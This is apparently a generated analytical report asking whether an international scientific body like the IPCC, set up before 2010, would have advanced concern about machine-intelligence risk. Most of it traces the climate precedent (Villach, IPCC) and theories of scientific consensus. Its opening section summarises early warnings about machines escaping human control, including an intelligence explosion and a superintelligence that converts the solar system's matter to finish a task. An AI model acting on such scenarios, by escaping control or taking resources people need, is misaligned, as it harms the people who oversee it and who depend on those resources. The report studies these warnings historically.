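# Would an international scientific assessment body have advanced concern about machine intelligence before 2010?

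## The question, the climate precedent and the warnings about machines before 2010

Climate change became a matter for governments within about three years of a scientific meeting in Villach, Austria. The scientists who met there in October 1985 concluded that policy makers should start dealing with global warming. In November 1988, government delegates opened the first session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed the science for governments ever since.

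Warnings that machines might outgrow human control go back further. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave one in 1951, and others followed over the next six decades. They came from individuals, and no organisation comparable to the ones behind Villach took them up. Whether that made a difference is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if a past fact had been different. If an international scientific body had assessed the danger before 2010, would scientists, international agencies or governments have begun to worry sooner?

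In this report, a scientific assessment is an organised review of what experts know about a question, written to inform decisions. Its host is the organisation that convenes it, pays for it, gives it a mandate and receives its findings. Machine-intelligence risk is the possibility that machines at least as capable as humans escape human control or cause harm on a very large scale.

### From Villach to the IPCC

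Three organisations hosted the climate meetings. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency through which states coordinate their weather services. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) dates from 1972. Skodvin notes in *Origin and Design* that it had an explicit mandate to keep the state of the global environment under assessment. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) was a non-governmental body whose members were scientific organisations rather than states.

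Their joint work began cautiously. WMO's first World Climate Conference, in Geneva in 1979, ended with a call for more research. In 1980 the three organisations brought climate specialists to Villach to assess carbon dioxide's effects on the atmosphere. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) recounts that the participants judged serious effects probable enough to justify an international research programme, but considered a plan for managing emissions premature. A meeting in 1983 looked at effects on ecosystems and society. Meanwhile, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin directed a longer study in Stockholm, funded mostly by UNEP. The study became the scientific basis for the second full assessment at Villach in October 1985.

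Eighty-nine people from 29 countries and the three host organisations attended the 1985 conference in a personal capacity. Its chairman, James Bruce, later recalled that the organisers had asked them to set aside their national policy perspectives. They warned that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a rise in temperature greater than any in human history. They also told governments that policies on energy and fossil fuels could affect how fast temperatures rose, and suggested that the hosts consider a global convention if one proved necessary. Their advice differed from that given in 1980, although the scientific estimates had hardly changed.

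In July 1986 the hosts set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with six members, two from each organisation. Bolin, who sat on it, remembered it as having "no money and no muscle". According to Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), the group had no formal duty to report even to its three sponsors' governing bodies, let alone to national governments.

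States took the next step in May 1987, when WMO's Congress, the assembly of its members, asked for arrangements to take the scientific work further. Shortly afterwards, the Executive Council asked WMO's Secretary-General to establish, together with UNEP, an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing climate change. The United States had pressed for an intergovernmental body as a compromise among its own agencies. Skodvin dates the IPCC to the Council's request, but the Council only agreed to create a panel of that name a year later, in WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988). The panel first met that November, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 6 December, according to the IPCC. The panel published its first report in 1990.

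According to Agrawala's chronology, the Executive Council made its request a full year before the events of 1988 that some participants have credited with producing the IPCC. Those events were a heat wave in the United States and a June conference in Toronto that called for a cut of about 20 per cent in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. They could not have caused the decision itself, but the heat and the headlines may well have raised interest in the panel once it existed.

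### Two kinds of host

An international expert assessment, like the one at Villach in 1985, brings together scientists from several countries who speak for themselves. In an intergovernmental body, such as the IPCC, the members are states. Skodvin insists on the distinction because people often get the IPCC's name wrong and call it "international". Scientists do the work in both cases, but in an intergovernmental body governments decide who attends. WMO's 1988 resolution called the choice of representative the "sole prerogative of sovereign governments" and recommended only that they send high-ranking people who knew the subject.

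The scientists at Villach could recommend what they liked because no ministry had to carry out their recommendations. For the same reason, a ministry could disown their report, as the US Department of Energy did on the ground that government officials had not prepared it. The IPCC, by contrast, gave scientists direct access to governments. Jean Ripert, who chaired the later negotiations for a climate treaty, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental character had educated many officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. But government involvement also led to a lasting suspicion that governments bargain over the panel's summaries.

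ICSU did not join as a host of the new panel. The organisation, now called the International Science Council, explains that after the scientists of the Villach meetings had put the subject before politicians, they thought research should stay independent of any government. Agrawala adds the simpler reason that the American proposal was for an intergovernmental mechanism and ICSU was not intergovernmental.

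Setting up a Villach-type host for machine-intelligence risk would have required one or two respected organisations, some money and a few dozen willing experts, while an IPCC-type host would have required governments that already wanted one.

### The warnings about machines

The six warnings that matter most for the period before 2010 are short texts, and most present a single author's exploratory thinking.

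Turing gave his warning in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He supposed that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He presented this as a consequence people would have to face, but gave no date and proposed no remedy.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in 1960. He warned that a machine that learns can act in ways its designer did not foresee, and faster than a person can step in. He argued that people should therefore be sure that the goal they give it is the one they really want, because they may not get the chance to correct it.

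I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any human could, that machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

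*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. Vinge gave the paper at a symposium whose proceedings NASA published. A government agency thus printed one of the warnings, but it had not asked for an assessment and did not have to respond to one.

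In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect well beyond a human's) among the ways humanity could end. In one of his examples, a machine given a mathematical problem turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) argued that people wrongly picture such a machine as a kind of person. He argued that possible minds vary enormously, that most goals give humans no special place, and that a machine might go quickly from harmless to overwhelming.

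Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit organisation in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out its position at the end of the period in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the danger came from indifference rather than malice, since a machine may have other uses for the resources people depend on. They conceded that an intelligence explosion might slow down as the easy improvements ran out, and that nobody could say with much confidence that human-level AI (a machine that matches adult humans across most intellectual tasks) would arrive in the next few decades. Their case rested on the size of the stakes and the impossibility of ruling out its arrival in that time.

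The same paper gives a fair idea of how few people were involved. The institute described itself as too small to do all the research it thought necessary, and cited a visiting fellows programme and an annual conference as its groundwork. For further reading, it recommended six works by four authors, and three of the six were by Bostrom. The list doesn't cover everyone working on the subject, and the paper's bibliography is longer, but a newcomer could have read the main texts in a week.

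Smallness alone does not settle the matter, because climate change had also been a small subject. A history published by the American Institute of Physics estimates that about 75 scientific papers on any aspect of climate change were published worldwide in 1975, ten years before the decisive Villach meeting, and describes a field without a committed sponsor. But climate scientists could turn to organisations that already collected weather data for governments and had reason to take an interest, while Yudkowsky and colleagues had no such organisations. They thought it worth funding, among other things, better ways to identify and combine expert opinion and methods for international cooperation on AI development, which is about as close as their paper comes to asking for an assessment body.

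### Making the question testable

"Would a host have advanced concern?" is too loose to answer, because "concern" could mean almost anything from a conference session to a treaty. Franz's study of climate change provides more specific criteria. She defines an agenda as the set of issues to which a particular group is paying serious attention, and she looks for different signs in different groups. A subject is on the agenda of scientists when they hold international conferences on it, agree on research plans or conduct assessments. It is on the agenda of international agencies when their governing boards discuss it, fund it or start projects, as UNEP did for the ozone layer from 1975. It is on the agenda of governments when ministers or heads of state attend to it; Franz does not count a General Assembly resolution to which no state responds. An issue can reach these groups in any order, she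 cautions.

Combining these three results with the two kinds of host and two periods gives twelve separate claims, and someone could sensibly accept some and reject others. The first period runs from about 1970 to 1989, when the climate hosts were taking shape and the available warnings came from Turing, Wiener and Good. The second runs from 2000 to 2009, when the IPCC could serve as a model and Vinge, Bostrom and eventually Yudkowsky had added their arguments.

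Two of the combinations can assume the result they are meant to test. If an international assessment held by scientists counts as a sign that the subject is on their agenda, then a Villach-type host produces that result by definition. A fair test has to look for something further, such as research programmes that outlast the meeting or papers by people who were not invited. The problem is worse with an IPCC-type host. States have to agree to create such a panel and then send representatives to it, so anyone who imagines one for machine intelligence in 1985 or 2005 has already assumed that governments were paying attention. For that host, it is more useful to ask whether governments had any reason to create it.

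Timing is also a problem in the second period. The IPCC first met three years after the 1985 Villach conference and eight years after the first Villach assessment. If a host had read Yudkowsky's chapter in 2008 and moved at the pace of the climate bodies, governments would not have had a panel before 2011. To matter by 2010, an assessment would have had to start early in the 2000s, when there was less literature to assess.

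### What a fair counterfactual may change

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, distinguishes two ways to test a causal claim when nobody can run an experiment. The analyst can look for other real cases in which the supposed cause was absent, or imagine the same case without it, while "everything else that is relevant is identical". Here the analyst has to imagine adding a host that was absent instead of removing a cause that was present, but everything else relevant must still stay the same.

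Fearon's account also explains why the climate case alone cannot answer the question. He counts degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. Climate change alone, with the host as the only explanation, gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a negative number means that the evidence cannot support a causal claim. Adding machine intelligence as a second case, one without a host, raises the figure to zero. But the two subjects differed in many other ways. For example, climate scientists had a continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air from the late 1950s. Counting that record as a second possible explanation brings the figure back to minus one. More real cases help, as do carefully imagined ones, but neither gives certainty, and Fearon declines to say firmly whether counterfactual argument is a sound method. He advises making each step explicit enough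 for others to attack.

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, tried to supply the missing standards with a set of criteria for separating plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. The first criterion in the list that *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) discusses is clarity about the supposed cause, the supposed outcome and the limits of each. In practice, that means changing one thing at a time, which is hard because organisations do not decide to hold assessments without a reason. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), an article in *World Politics*, argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, on the logic that links cause to outcome, and on their fit with the evidence.

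In a worked example, Agrawala considers whether an intergovernmental climate panel could have been created sooner. Agrawala observes that WMO had set up a panel of experts on climate change in 1974, but that the science was then too sketchy to interest policy makers, and the first real opening came just after the Villach meeting in 1985. The exercise is persuasive because it changes the date of a single decision and leaves the science as it was. It is also a caution for the present question, since WMO had its experts in place eleven years before Villach.

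For machine intelligence, then, the counterfactual may add only one decision, in which an organisation with standing among scientists and governments agrees to convene an assessment of machine-intelligence risk, pay for it and receive the findings. It must leave unchanged the state of AI research at the time, the opinions researchers held before the meeting, the small number of people who had written about the danger, and the interests and rivalries of states. Opinions may change during the meeting, because that would be an effect of the organisation's decision to host it. The counterfactual may not use anything that happened in AI after 2010.

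The easiest way to rig this thought experiment is through the choice of participants. If the imagined organisers invite Good in 1975, or Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2005, and fill the other seats with people who agree with them, the conclusion is guaranteed and proves nothing. The Villach organisers chose government scientists and academics, some of them from neighbouring fields. An honest version would need a roughly similar mix, made up mostly of established AI researchers.

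Theories about how assessments influence governments come largely from studies of climate change, the ozone layer and similar environmental problems, so applying any of them to machines is an inference. The theories point to four different answers.

One answer is that an international body creates concern. Experts who meet under a global mandate, without national instructions, may draw bolder conclusions from facts they already had, and a meeting on machine intelligence could have gone the same way. A second answer is that institutions follow scientific consensus, meaning broad agreement among the relevant experts on what causes a problem and roughly how large it is. Without that agreement, an international body would have had little to pass on. A third answer is that governments create these bodies for their own reasons, and before 2010 they had no comparable reason to want one for machine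 intelligence. The last answer is that such a body would have gathered the leading AI researchers of the day, found most of them unworried, and given their doubts about the danger more authority.

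## The view that an international host creates concern

Between 1979 and 1985, several groups of scientists estimated how much rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Their estimates barely differed, yet the groups gave governments very different advice. Franz built her study of Villach around that contrast, which is the main evidence that the organisations behind an assessment can change what scientists will tell governments.

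Franz was testing the usual account of the 1985 conference. Jill Jäger, an environmental scientist who attended it and helped to edit the study behind it, had written with Tim O'Riordan that scientists reached an international consensus there on how serious the problem could be, and that this was when the subject moved onto the political agenda. If a new consensus was responsible, the scientific conclusions of 1985 should have differed from earlier ones, but Franz found that they hardly did. The participants had made a new judgement about familiar facts, which she attributed to the kind of group they formed, their emphasis on one finding that made the danger look nearer, and a new belief that countries could agree on environmental treaties.

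### Similar estimates, different advice

The usual measure was the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if carbon dioxide doubled.

| Assessment | Organised by | Estimated warming | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charney report", 1979 | US National Academy of Sciences | 1.5–4.5 °C | None that Franz reports |
| Villach, 1980 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | 1.5–4.5 °C | Cooperate on research; too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide |
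| *Changing Climate*, 1983 | US National Research Council | No separate figure in Franz, who calls the ranges "very similar across reports" | More research; no policies yet to limit emissions |
| Villach, 1985 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | 1.5–4.5 °C | Take the findings into account in policy; the hosts should consider a treaty if necessary |

The estimates changed slightly in between, but none of the changes was a reason for haste. Participants at the interim meeting at Villach in 1983 gave a range of 1.5 to 4 °C and warned that the true range might be wider, because the models left out some feedbacks. The Stockholm study that Bolin directed for the 1985 conference put the upper end at 5.5 °C, and the conference brought it back to 4.5 °C. The study also projected that carbon dioxide would accumulate somewhat more slowly than the scientists of 1980 and the research council had expected.

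Bolin's team had attributed the warming already observed to human emissions. The Villach conference, which drew on the team's study, said only that the warming was consistent with those emissions and that nobody could yet rigorously prove the link. But the participants also told governments that their plans for dams, farms, coastal defences and power supplies assumed the past climate was a good guide to the future, and that this assumption no longer held.

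Franz acknowledges that methods had improved by 1985 and that scientists reported the same range with more confidence. An estimate that holds up through several years of better models is a stronger reason to act than a new one, which leaves some room for the rival theory that consensus comes first. But the research council was working only two years before the conference, and it is hard to believe that two years of extra confidence explain the whole shift from "no policies yet" to a possible treaty.

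### What the hosts contributed

The 89 participants spoke only for themselves, but the hosts' choices meant that many of them knew how ministries operated. According to Franz, people selected by UNEP and WMO were likely to work for governments or under contract to them, while ICSU mostly chose academics.

The hosts also asked for policy advice, and strongly, as Bruce remembered it. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, urged the participants to recommend an international committee on greenhouse gases and to encourage a debate about the costs and benefits of a radical shift away from fossil fuels. James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped the participants would lay a foundation for national and international policies. Donald Smith of WMO was the most restrained, and mainly wanted a clear statement of current knowledge and guidance for research. The participants discussed the science in one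 day, with very little dissent, which left most of the week to discuss how to respond.

The research council's committee had a different brief. Congress had authorised its study in a law about carbon-intensive fuels, and the Department of Energy was the main agency managing the research. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote part of the report, explained that this was why the committee had concentrated on carbon dioxide. The committee also had to consider whether American policy could realistically deal with the problem. The Villach participants did not have to consider any one country's interests, and Jäger thought this was one reason for the conference's success. In an interview for the City of Villach's *Villach 1985 "The week that climate changed"*, she said that because people had come as scientists, they could discuss the problem and possible solutions without pressure to leave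 things out for political reasons.

The US Environmental Protection Agency also published an assessment in 1983, and it counts against this explanation. It used the same range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and Agrawala describes its picture of uncontrolled climate change as potentially catastrophic. So a national agency had already sounded the alarm without an international host. A national mandate does not always make scientists cautious, and it may make them less so if the agency's job is to protect the environment. But an agency of one government could not easily give its assessment credibility abroad. Skodvin repeats a conversation from the mid-1980s in which the climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort. Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part.

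The mixture of people at Villach also had an effect. Biologists, other natural scientists and engineers attended alongside the climate specialists. Many of them worked in government departments and had never looked closely at climate research, and they were surprised at how soon serious changes might come. Some had already heard practical questions at home. Bruce, then head of Canada's weather service, recalled that an Alberta official had asked him whether the province was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought if the area was going to stay dry anyway. Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who joined the work shortly after the conference, realised that even the lowest estimates would transform his field.

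The newcomers may also have affected the specialists. Climate scientists had known for years that gases other than carbon dioxide contributed to warming. At Villach they had to explain this to people who had not known it and who immediately saw what it meant for their own work. Bruce called it "the biggest buzz of the conference". Franz thinks the climate scientists then used the finding to justify a call for urgent action. This is plausible, but it relies on what participants remembered when she interviewed them in 1997.

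Tolba's ambitions are easier to document, because some of the evidence dates from the time. In March 1985, seven months before the conference, he opened the Vienna meeting where governments adopted the Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. In his speech, *Facing a Distant Threat* (Tolba 1985), he told the delegates that "no aspect of our business is more valuable than international accord". He said that earlier treaties had dealt with damage people could already see, such as vanishing species or polluted coasts, while this one concerned a danger that seemed far off and whose size nobody knew. He rejected the argument that, because no one had yet recorded a statistically significant loss of ozone, industry could go on making ozone-depleting chemicals.

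Tolba wanted to do the same for the climate. Agrawala notes that UNEP's long-range planning document of 1985 called for a climate convention, and that Tolba began consulting WMO and ICSU about one after Villach. Peter Usher, who represented UNEP in the ozone talks, told Franz that UNEP had found a niche as a broker of treaties and wanted to keep it. An energetic host can turn a scientific finding into a proposal that governments have to consider. But if UNEP already wanted a treaty, some of the boldness at Villach may have come from the sponsor that paid for most of the background study, rather than from the scientists' joint work.

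Finally, the hosts came back to the subject. The International Science Council's account of Villach describes Bolin and other participants talking on the train home from the 1980 meeting about the need for something wider, deeper and more international. UNEP started the new study, and in 1983 the three organisations held a smaller meeting so that biologists could learn what the climate models could predict and modellers could learn which variables the biologists needed. By October 1985 the participants had a long report that most of them accepted as the best available, which a single conference could not have produced.

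### Thomas Malone's change of mind

The American scientist Thomas Malone's change of position was unusually well documented. He had taken part in the research council's 1983 study, and in 1984 he told Congress that the uncertainties called for "caution not panic". In his closing remarks at Villach, he said he was reversing a position he had held "a year or so ago", and that it was now time to begin the long and tedious work of framing a convention on greenhouse gases, climate change and energy.

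Malone's case is useful because the same person can be compared at the research council and at Villach. He changed his mind, which suggests that the difference between the two was not simply due to the Villach hosts inviting bolder people. His statement is in the published conference record, so it does not depend on anyone's memory.

The reasons Malone gave for his reversal make the case less clear. He said he was surprised that the other greenhouse gases accounted for so much of the expected warming, which brought serious consequences several decades closer. But Franz points out that the 1983 study had also discussed those gases and still advised caution. Malone mentioned better climate models and more attention to ecosystems. He also thought people had come to accept that human activities could change the whole planet, and gave the ozone agreement as a sign of this. He would have heard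 about that agreement even if he had not attended the conference. The conference gave him an occasion to announce his reversal and colleagues who were moving the same way, but his remarks don't show whether he would have stayed cautious without it.

### How the conclusions reached governments

The conference attracted almost no attention at first. According to the City of Villach, the press did not cover it, and the archives contain no photographs of it. The participants had recommended telling the public more about greenhouse gases, but Franz found that the conference's leaders made no effort to distribute its conclusions. Bruce told her that WMO and UNEP had used the report mainly as an internal document. Most of what followed depended on individual participants who had positions elsewhere.

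Gordon Goodman, who directed the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, was one of them. He had attended the conference and was a special adviser on energy to the World Commission on Environment and Development, which the UN General Assembly had set up in 1983 under Gro Harlem Brundtland. Several people who knew the work credit him with drafting the climate passages of the commission's 1987 report, *Our Common Future*. The report relied almost entirely on Villach for that subject and concluded that it was urgent to begin acting. It was reprinted six times in its first year. When the commission presented it to the General Assembly, a speech by the representative of the Maldives helped turn the discussion towards climate. Franz found no sign that the conference's chairmen or the main editors of its background study had contacted the commission, so this route may have depended on Goodman alone.

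The commission also led to the Toronto conference of June 1988. At the commission's public hearings in May 1986, Canada's environment minister offered to host a large international meeting on the atmosphere. Bruce's weather service organised it, and Jäger wrote a background paper based on the Villach findings. Goodman, George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center and Michael Oppenheimer, who headed the Environmental Defense Fund's work on the atmosphere, organised two policy workshops in late 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. According to Agrawala, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for the workshops.

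In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer recalls that in the mid-1980s he was deeply worried about the climate but did not know how to interest governments. He thinks the main achievement of the hosts' advisory group was perhaps to give "official auspices" to him and his more activist colleagues. Such backing may be the most practical help a host can give a small group of worried experts. The organisers of the workshops would have worked on the same problem anyway, but now they did so on behalf of two UN agencies and the world's scientific unions.

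The delegates at the Toronto conference took up the workshops' idea of setting a target and a date, but not the calculation behind it. The workshops had proposed that warming should not exceed 0.1 °C per decade, which by their estimate could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 per cent. The conference, with 341 delegates from 46 countries, chose a goal of about 20 per cent. Participants gave Franz different accounts of where that figure came from. Some credited a working group on energy, which estimated that half the cut could come from greater efficiency and half from cleaner sources, while others said that environmental organisations had pushed it through.

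Villach's influence is harder to see in West Germany. The climatologist Egon Degens attended the conference and later discussed the subject with the German Physical Society. The society published a warning of a "climate catastrophe" in November 1985, and it reached the press in January 1986, with pictures of Cologne Cathedral standing in the North Sea. The report drove German climate policy for years. But the society, a national body, had been studying the subject since the early 1980s and published only a few weeks after Villach, so the conference can at most have given a final push to work that was already under way.

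The conference gained attention in Washington partly because Department of Energy officials complained loudly about it when they got home. But the attention did not amount to a policy. The American scientist William Kellogg wrote in 1987 that he had yet to see an important government or industry decision that took climate change into account.

### The same hosts in 1980

An international host was not enough to create concern at the 1980 Villach meeting. WMO, UNEP and ICSU hosted that meeting too, and the participants came from physics, chemistry, meteorology, geography and other fields, but they recommended only research. Rowlands (1995), quoted by the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, judged the meeting's political impact negligible.

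The 1980 meeting did affect the scientists who attended. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer, told the International Science Council that this was when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". They called for research "as a matter of urgency", but few people outside the meeting saw the results. So the hosts had already helped create concern among scientists in 1980, and something else must explain why the scientists took another five years to be ready to pass it on to governments.

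The participants themselves usually pointed to the other greenhouse gases, such as methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators and spray cans. A paper by Ramanathan and colleagues, which appeared while Bolin's team was finishing its study, showed how much these gases added to the effect of carbon dioxide. Bolin's team expected carbon dioxide alone to double some time between about 2050 and the years after 2100, but with the other gases included, the equivalent of a doubling might come as early as 2030. Jäger remembered the realisation that large changes could come within the participants' lifetimes. Tolba and Smith both mentioned the other gases in their speeches at the conference, so this account doesn't rest only on later recollections.

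Franz doubts that the finding explains as much as the participants thought. Scientists had published on these gases since 1975, and in 1983 the research council had strongly urged more attention to them. After the conference, the political debate returned at once to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. If the discovery had redefined the problem, she would have expected new groups to join the debate, such as cattle ranchers or rice farmers, whose work releases methane, but none did. She thinks the finding mattered mostly because it justified urgency.

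She may be too dismissive. Bringing a date forward from late in the next century to 2030 matters a great deal to people who plan dams or coastal defences, whether or not ranchers notice. But the research council's example shows that scientists could know about the other gases and still advise governments to wait.

The Vienna convention had also changed expectations. In 1983 the research council doubted that a strategy for controlling carbon dioxide could work, because it would need a global agreement and few environmental treaties had succeeded. Schelling considered the chance that the Soviet Union, China and the United States would agree to restrict fossil fuels "negligible". The council listed the ozone layer among the problems on which even modest progress takes decades, but governments signed the convention to protect it less than two years later.

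That convention required little of them. A paper that UNEP prepared for its committee on the ozone layer describes a text of 21 articles, with technical annexes on research and exchanging information, and notes that states had failed to agree on an accompanying protocol. These limited requirements made the convention easier to imitate. The participants at Villach only needed to believe that governments might sign a similar framework for the climate and argue about limits later, not that they would soon give up coal.

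Comparing 1980 with 1985 therefore leaves the hosts' contribution uncertain. The hosts were the same both times, but the expected date of serious warming, the record of environmental treaties and the range of participants had all changed. Franz warns that an assessment may be only one step in a longer causal sequence, because the events that made the scientists bolder may also have made governments more attentive. Even so, someone had to invite the engineers, pay for three years of preparation and ask for advice that governments had not requested. The fairest reading is that the hosts increased the effect of favourable conditions, and that in 1980, without those conditions, they could do little beyond convincing the scientists.

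### Which of these conditions existed for machine intelligence?

Franz wrote only about climate, so applying her explanation to machine intelligence is an inference. A host could have chosen to reproduce some of what mattered at Villach by inviting people in a personal capacity, mixing specialists with outsiders and holding a second meeting. The rest depended on circumstances, most of which were missing before 2010.

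Freedom from national mandates would probably have changed little. It mattered at Villach because several governments already employed climate scientists or commissioned assessments from them, and officials could object to what they wrote. Turing, Wiener, Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky needed no ministry's approval to publish their warnings. A host might have freed established AI researchers who had private worries but felt unable to express them. An invitation to speak for themselves could have mattered a good deal if there were many such researchers, but if there were few, the meeting would have given a better platform to people who were already speaking.

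In either period, the organisers could have invited a mixed audience of economists, military planners and engineers who ran automated systems. Good's argument might have startled them as the other greenhouse gases startled the biologists at Villach, because it too makes a remote danger seem closer. But it shortens only the time between the first machine as capable as a human and machines far beyond that, and does not help anyone estimate when the first one will arrive. An engineer could leave Villach with a date, a range of temperatures and a rise in sea level of between 20 and 140 centimetres. The closest equivalent for machines was one writer's forecast, Vinge's prediction in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years. Outsiders would have had to ask the AI researchers in the room whether to believe it.

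Nobody is known to have done for machine intelligence what Tolba did for the ozone layer. He led an organisation with a mandate to watch over the environment, had just seen one treaty through and had a staff eager for another. His speech in Vienna suggests that international officials can care about damage they cannot yet see, so a comparable official might have taken an interest in a distant danger from machines. But Tolba had something definite to regulate. He could name the chemicals and quote figures for their production, which in 1983 was 21 per cent below its 1974 peak but rising again. Before 2010, an official who wanted a treaty on machine intelligence would have had trouble saying what it should limit.

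A host could most easily have copied the repeated meetings of the Villach process. The Singularity Institute held an annual conference, but the institute existed to promote concern about the subject, and no agency's governing body was waiting for the results. At the pace of the climate meetings, a real assessment cycle that began in 1975 could have held three meetings by 1985. One that began in 2003 would have reached its second full assessment in 2008, leaving two years to act on it. Either would also have needed something new to discuss at the later meetings. The climate scientists returned to Villach with a finding that the danger was decades closer than expected. It is difficult to name an AI result before 2010 that would have made the danger seem that much closer to people who doubted Good's argument.

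The Villach conference's conclusions spread partly through luck. The Brundtland commission was already at work when the conference ended, its subject included the climate, and Goodman belonged to both groups. A report on machine intelligence would have had no obvious place in an inquiry into environment and development. The United Nations World Summit on the Information Society, held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, was a more suitable opening. Using it would still have required a finished assessment by about 2002 and someone to do there what Goodman did for the climate.

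The example of an earlier treaty is the one circumstance that clearly became more favourable with time. In 1975, someone proposing an assessment of machine intelligence could not have cited a global convention on a future danger. By 2005 there were conventions on both ozone and climate, and the IPCC had published three full reports. An organisation that wanted to host an assessment would have known how to set one up and could have argued that the method worked. On Franz's account, though, Villach succeeded in 1985 because the example of an earlier treaty coincided with a nearer date for the danger and a sponsor who wanted to use both.

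## The view that institutions follow scientific consensus

The rival view is that governments find or build an institution to deal with a problem once scientists agree about it. Until then, an international meeting does little more than give scientists a place to argue. On this view, the 1985 Villach meeting succeeded because climate research had matured, regardless of who organized it. Peter Usher of UNEP told Franz that by the mid-1980s "the science was solid".

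If institutions follow scientific consensus, an international body assessing machine-intelligence risk before 2010 would have come too early. The evidence for this view comes from quarantine, pollution and similar subjects, so applying it to machine intelligence is again an inference.

### Quarantine and cholera

In a 1989 study that Franz summarises, the economist Richard Cooper based his argument on the history of public health. In the nineteenth century, governments tried to keep cholera, plague and other epidemics out of their countries without knowing how the diseases spread. They adopted very different rules, or none, and their conferences on the subject ended in conflict.

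The first International Sanitary Conference opened in Paris in 1851. According to Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy*, it aimed to harmonise quarantine rules for ships. Conflicting rules cost merchants money, and the conference's president promised that it would serve Mediterranean trade as well as public health. The delegates did not reach a widespread commitment. Governments agreed on a first convention, which dealt with cholera, only at the seventh conference, in Venice in 1892.

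The dispute over causes was also a dispute over who should pay. A port that held ships in quarantine was protecting its people if travellers carried cholera, but damaging trade for nothing if the disease came from filth and bad air in the city itself. Cooper concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate "so long as costs are positive and benefits are uncertain". He added that when countries disagree about what an action will achieve, at least some will doubt the benefits others promise. He dated real cooperation to the early 1900s, once scientists agreed on how the diseases spread.

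The dates fit this account only loosely. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and 1884, yet the 1885 conference in Rome ended without an agreement. Either delegates needed years to accept the discovery, or their trading interests also had to change before they could agree. Cooper's history shows that agreement on causes helped, but it can't rule out other obstacles to government action.

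### Krasner, Haas and Benedick on expert agreement

Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, used the same history in a more general theory of regimes, the shared principles, rules and procedures by which states manage a subject such as trade or money. He noted that each country's health rules depended largely on political concerns before scientists found the microbe that causes cholera and learned that mosquitoes carry yellow fever, and on accepted scientific knowledge afterwards.

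Krasner concluded, "Without consensus, knowledge can have little impact on regime development". If only some parties believe something, its effect depends entirely on how powerful they are. But he ranked knowledge below self-interest and political power, because it adds to their effect and usually cannot create a regime alone. If he is right, scientific agreement alone will not usually lead governments to act.

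Krasner's conclusion is partly true by definition. He took his definition of knowledge from the political scientist Ernst Haas, who meant technical information, and theories about it, on which interested parties agree sufficiently for it to guide policy. On that definition, an idea counts as knowledge only once there is agreement on it. The word "sufficiently" is also a problem, because a historian who knows that a treaty succeeded will be tempted to decide that the agreement behind it was sufficient.

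Ernst Haas's son Peter described the people who supply such knowledge. In *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy makers can use. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical task. They need not be natural scientists or come from the same discipline.

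Such a community gains influence because officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what is in their country's interest, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain the problem, and some get posts in ministries or international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the original request. Haas thought that officials often need a crisis or a shock before they ask for help, though a scientific finding that reaches the news can provide the shock.

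Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, governments have tended to settle the matter on political grounds instead. According to Franz's summary, Haas's earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean found that a joint plan required agreement among scientists with high-level access to their governments.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea of epistemic communities had hardly developed since 1992. Most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. That is a weak basis for a general rule, because a researcher who studies one successful community learns little about how often experts agreed and governments ignored them.

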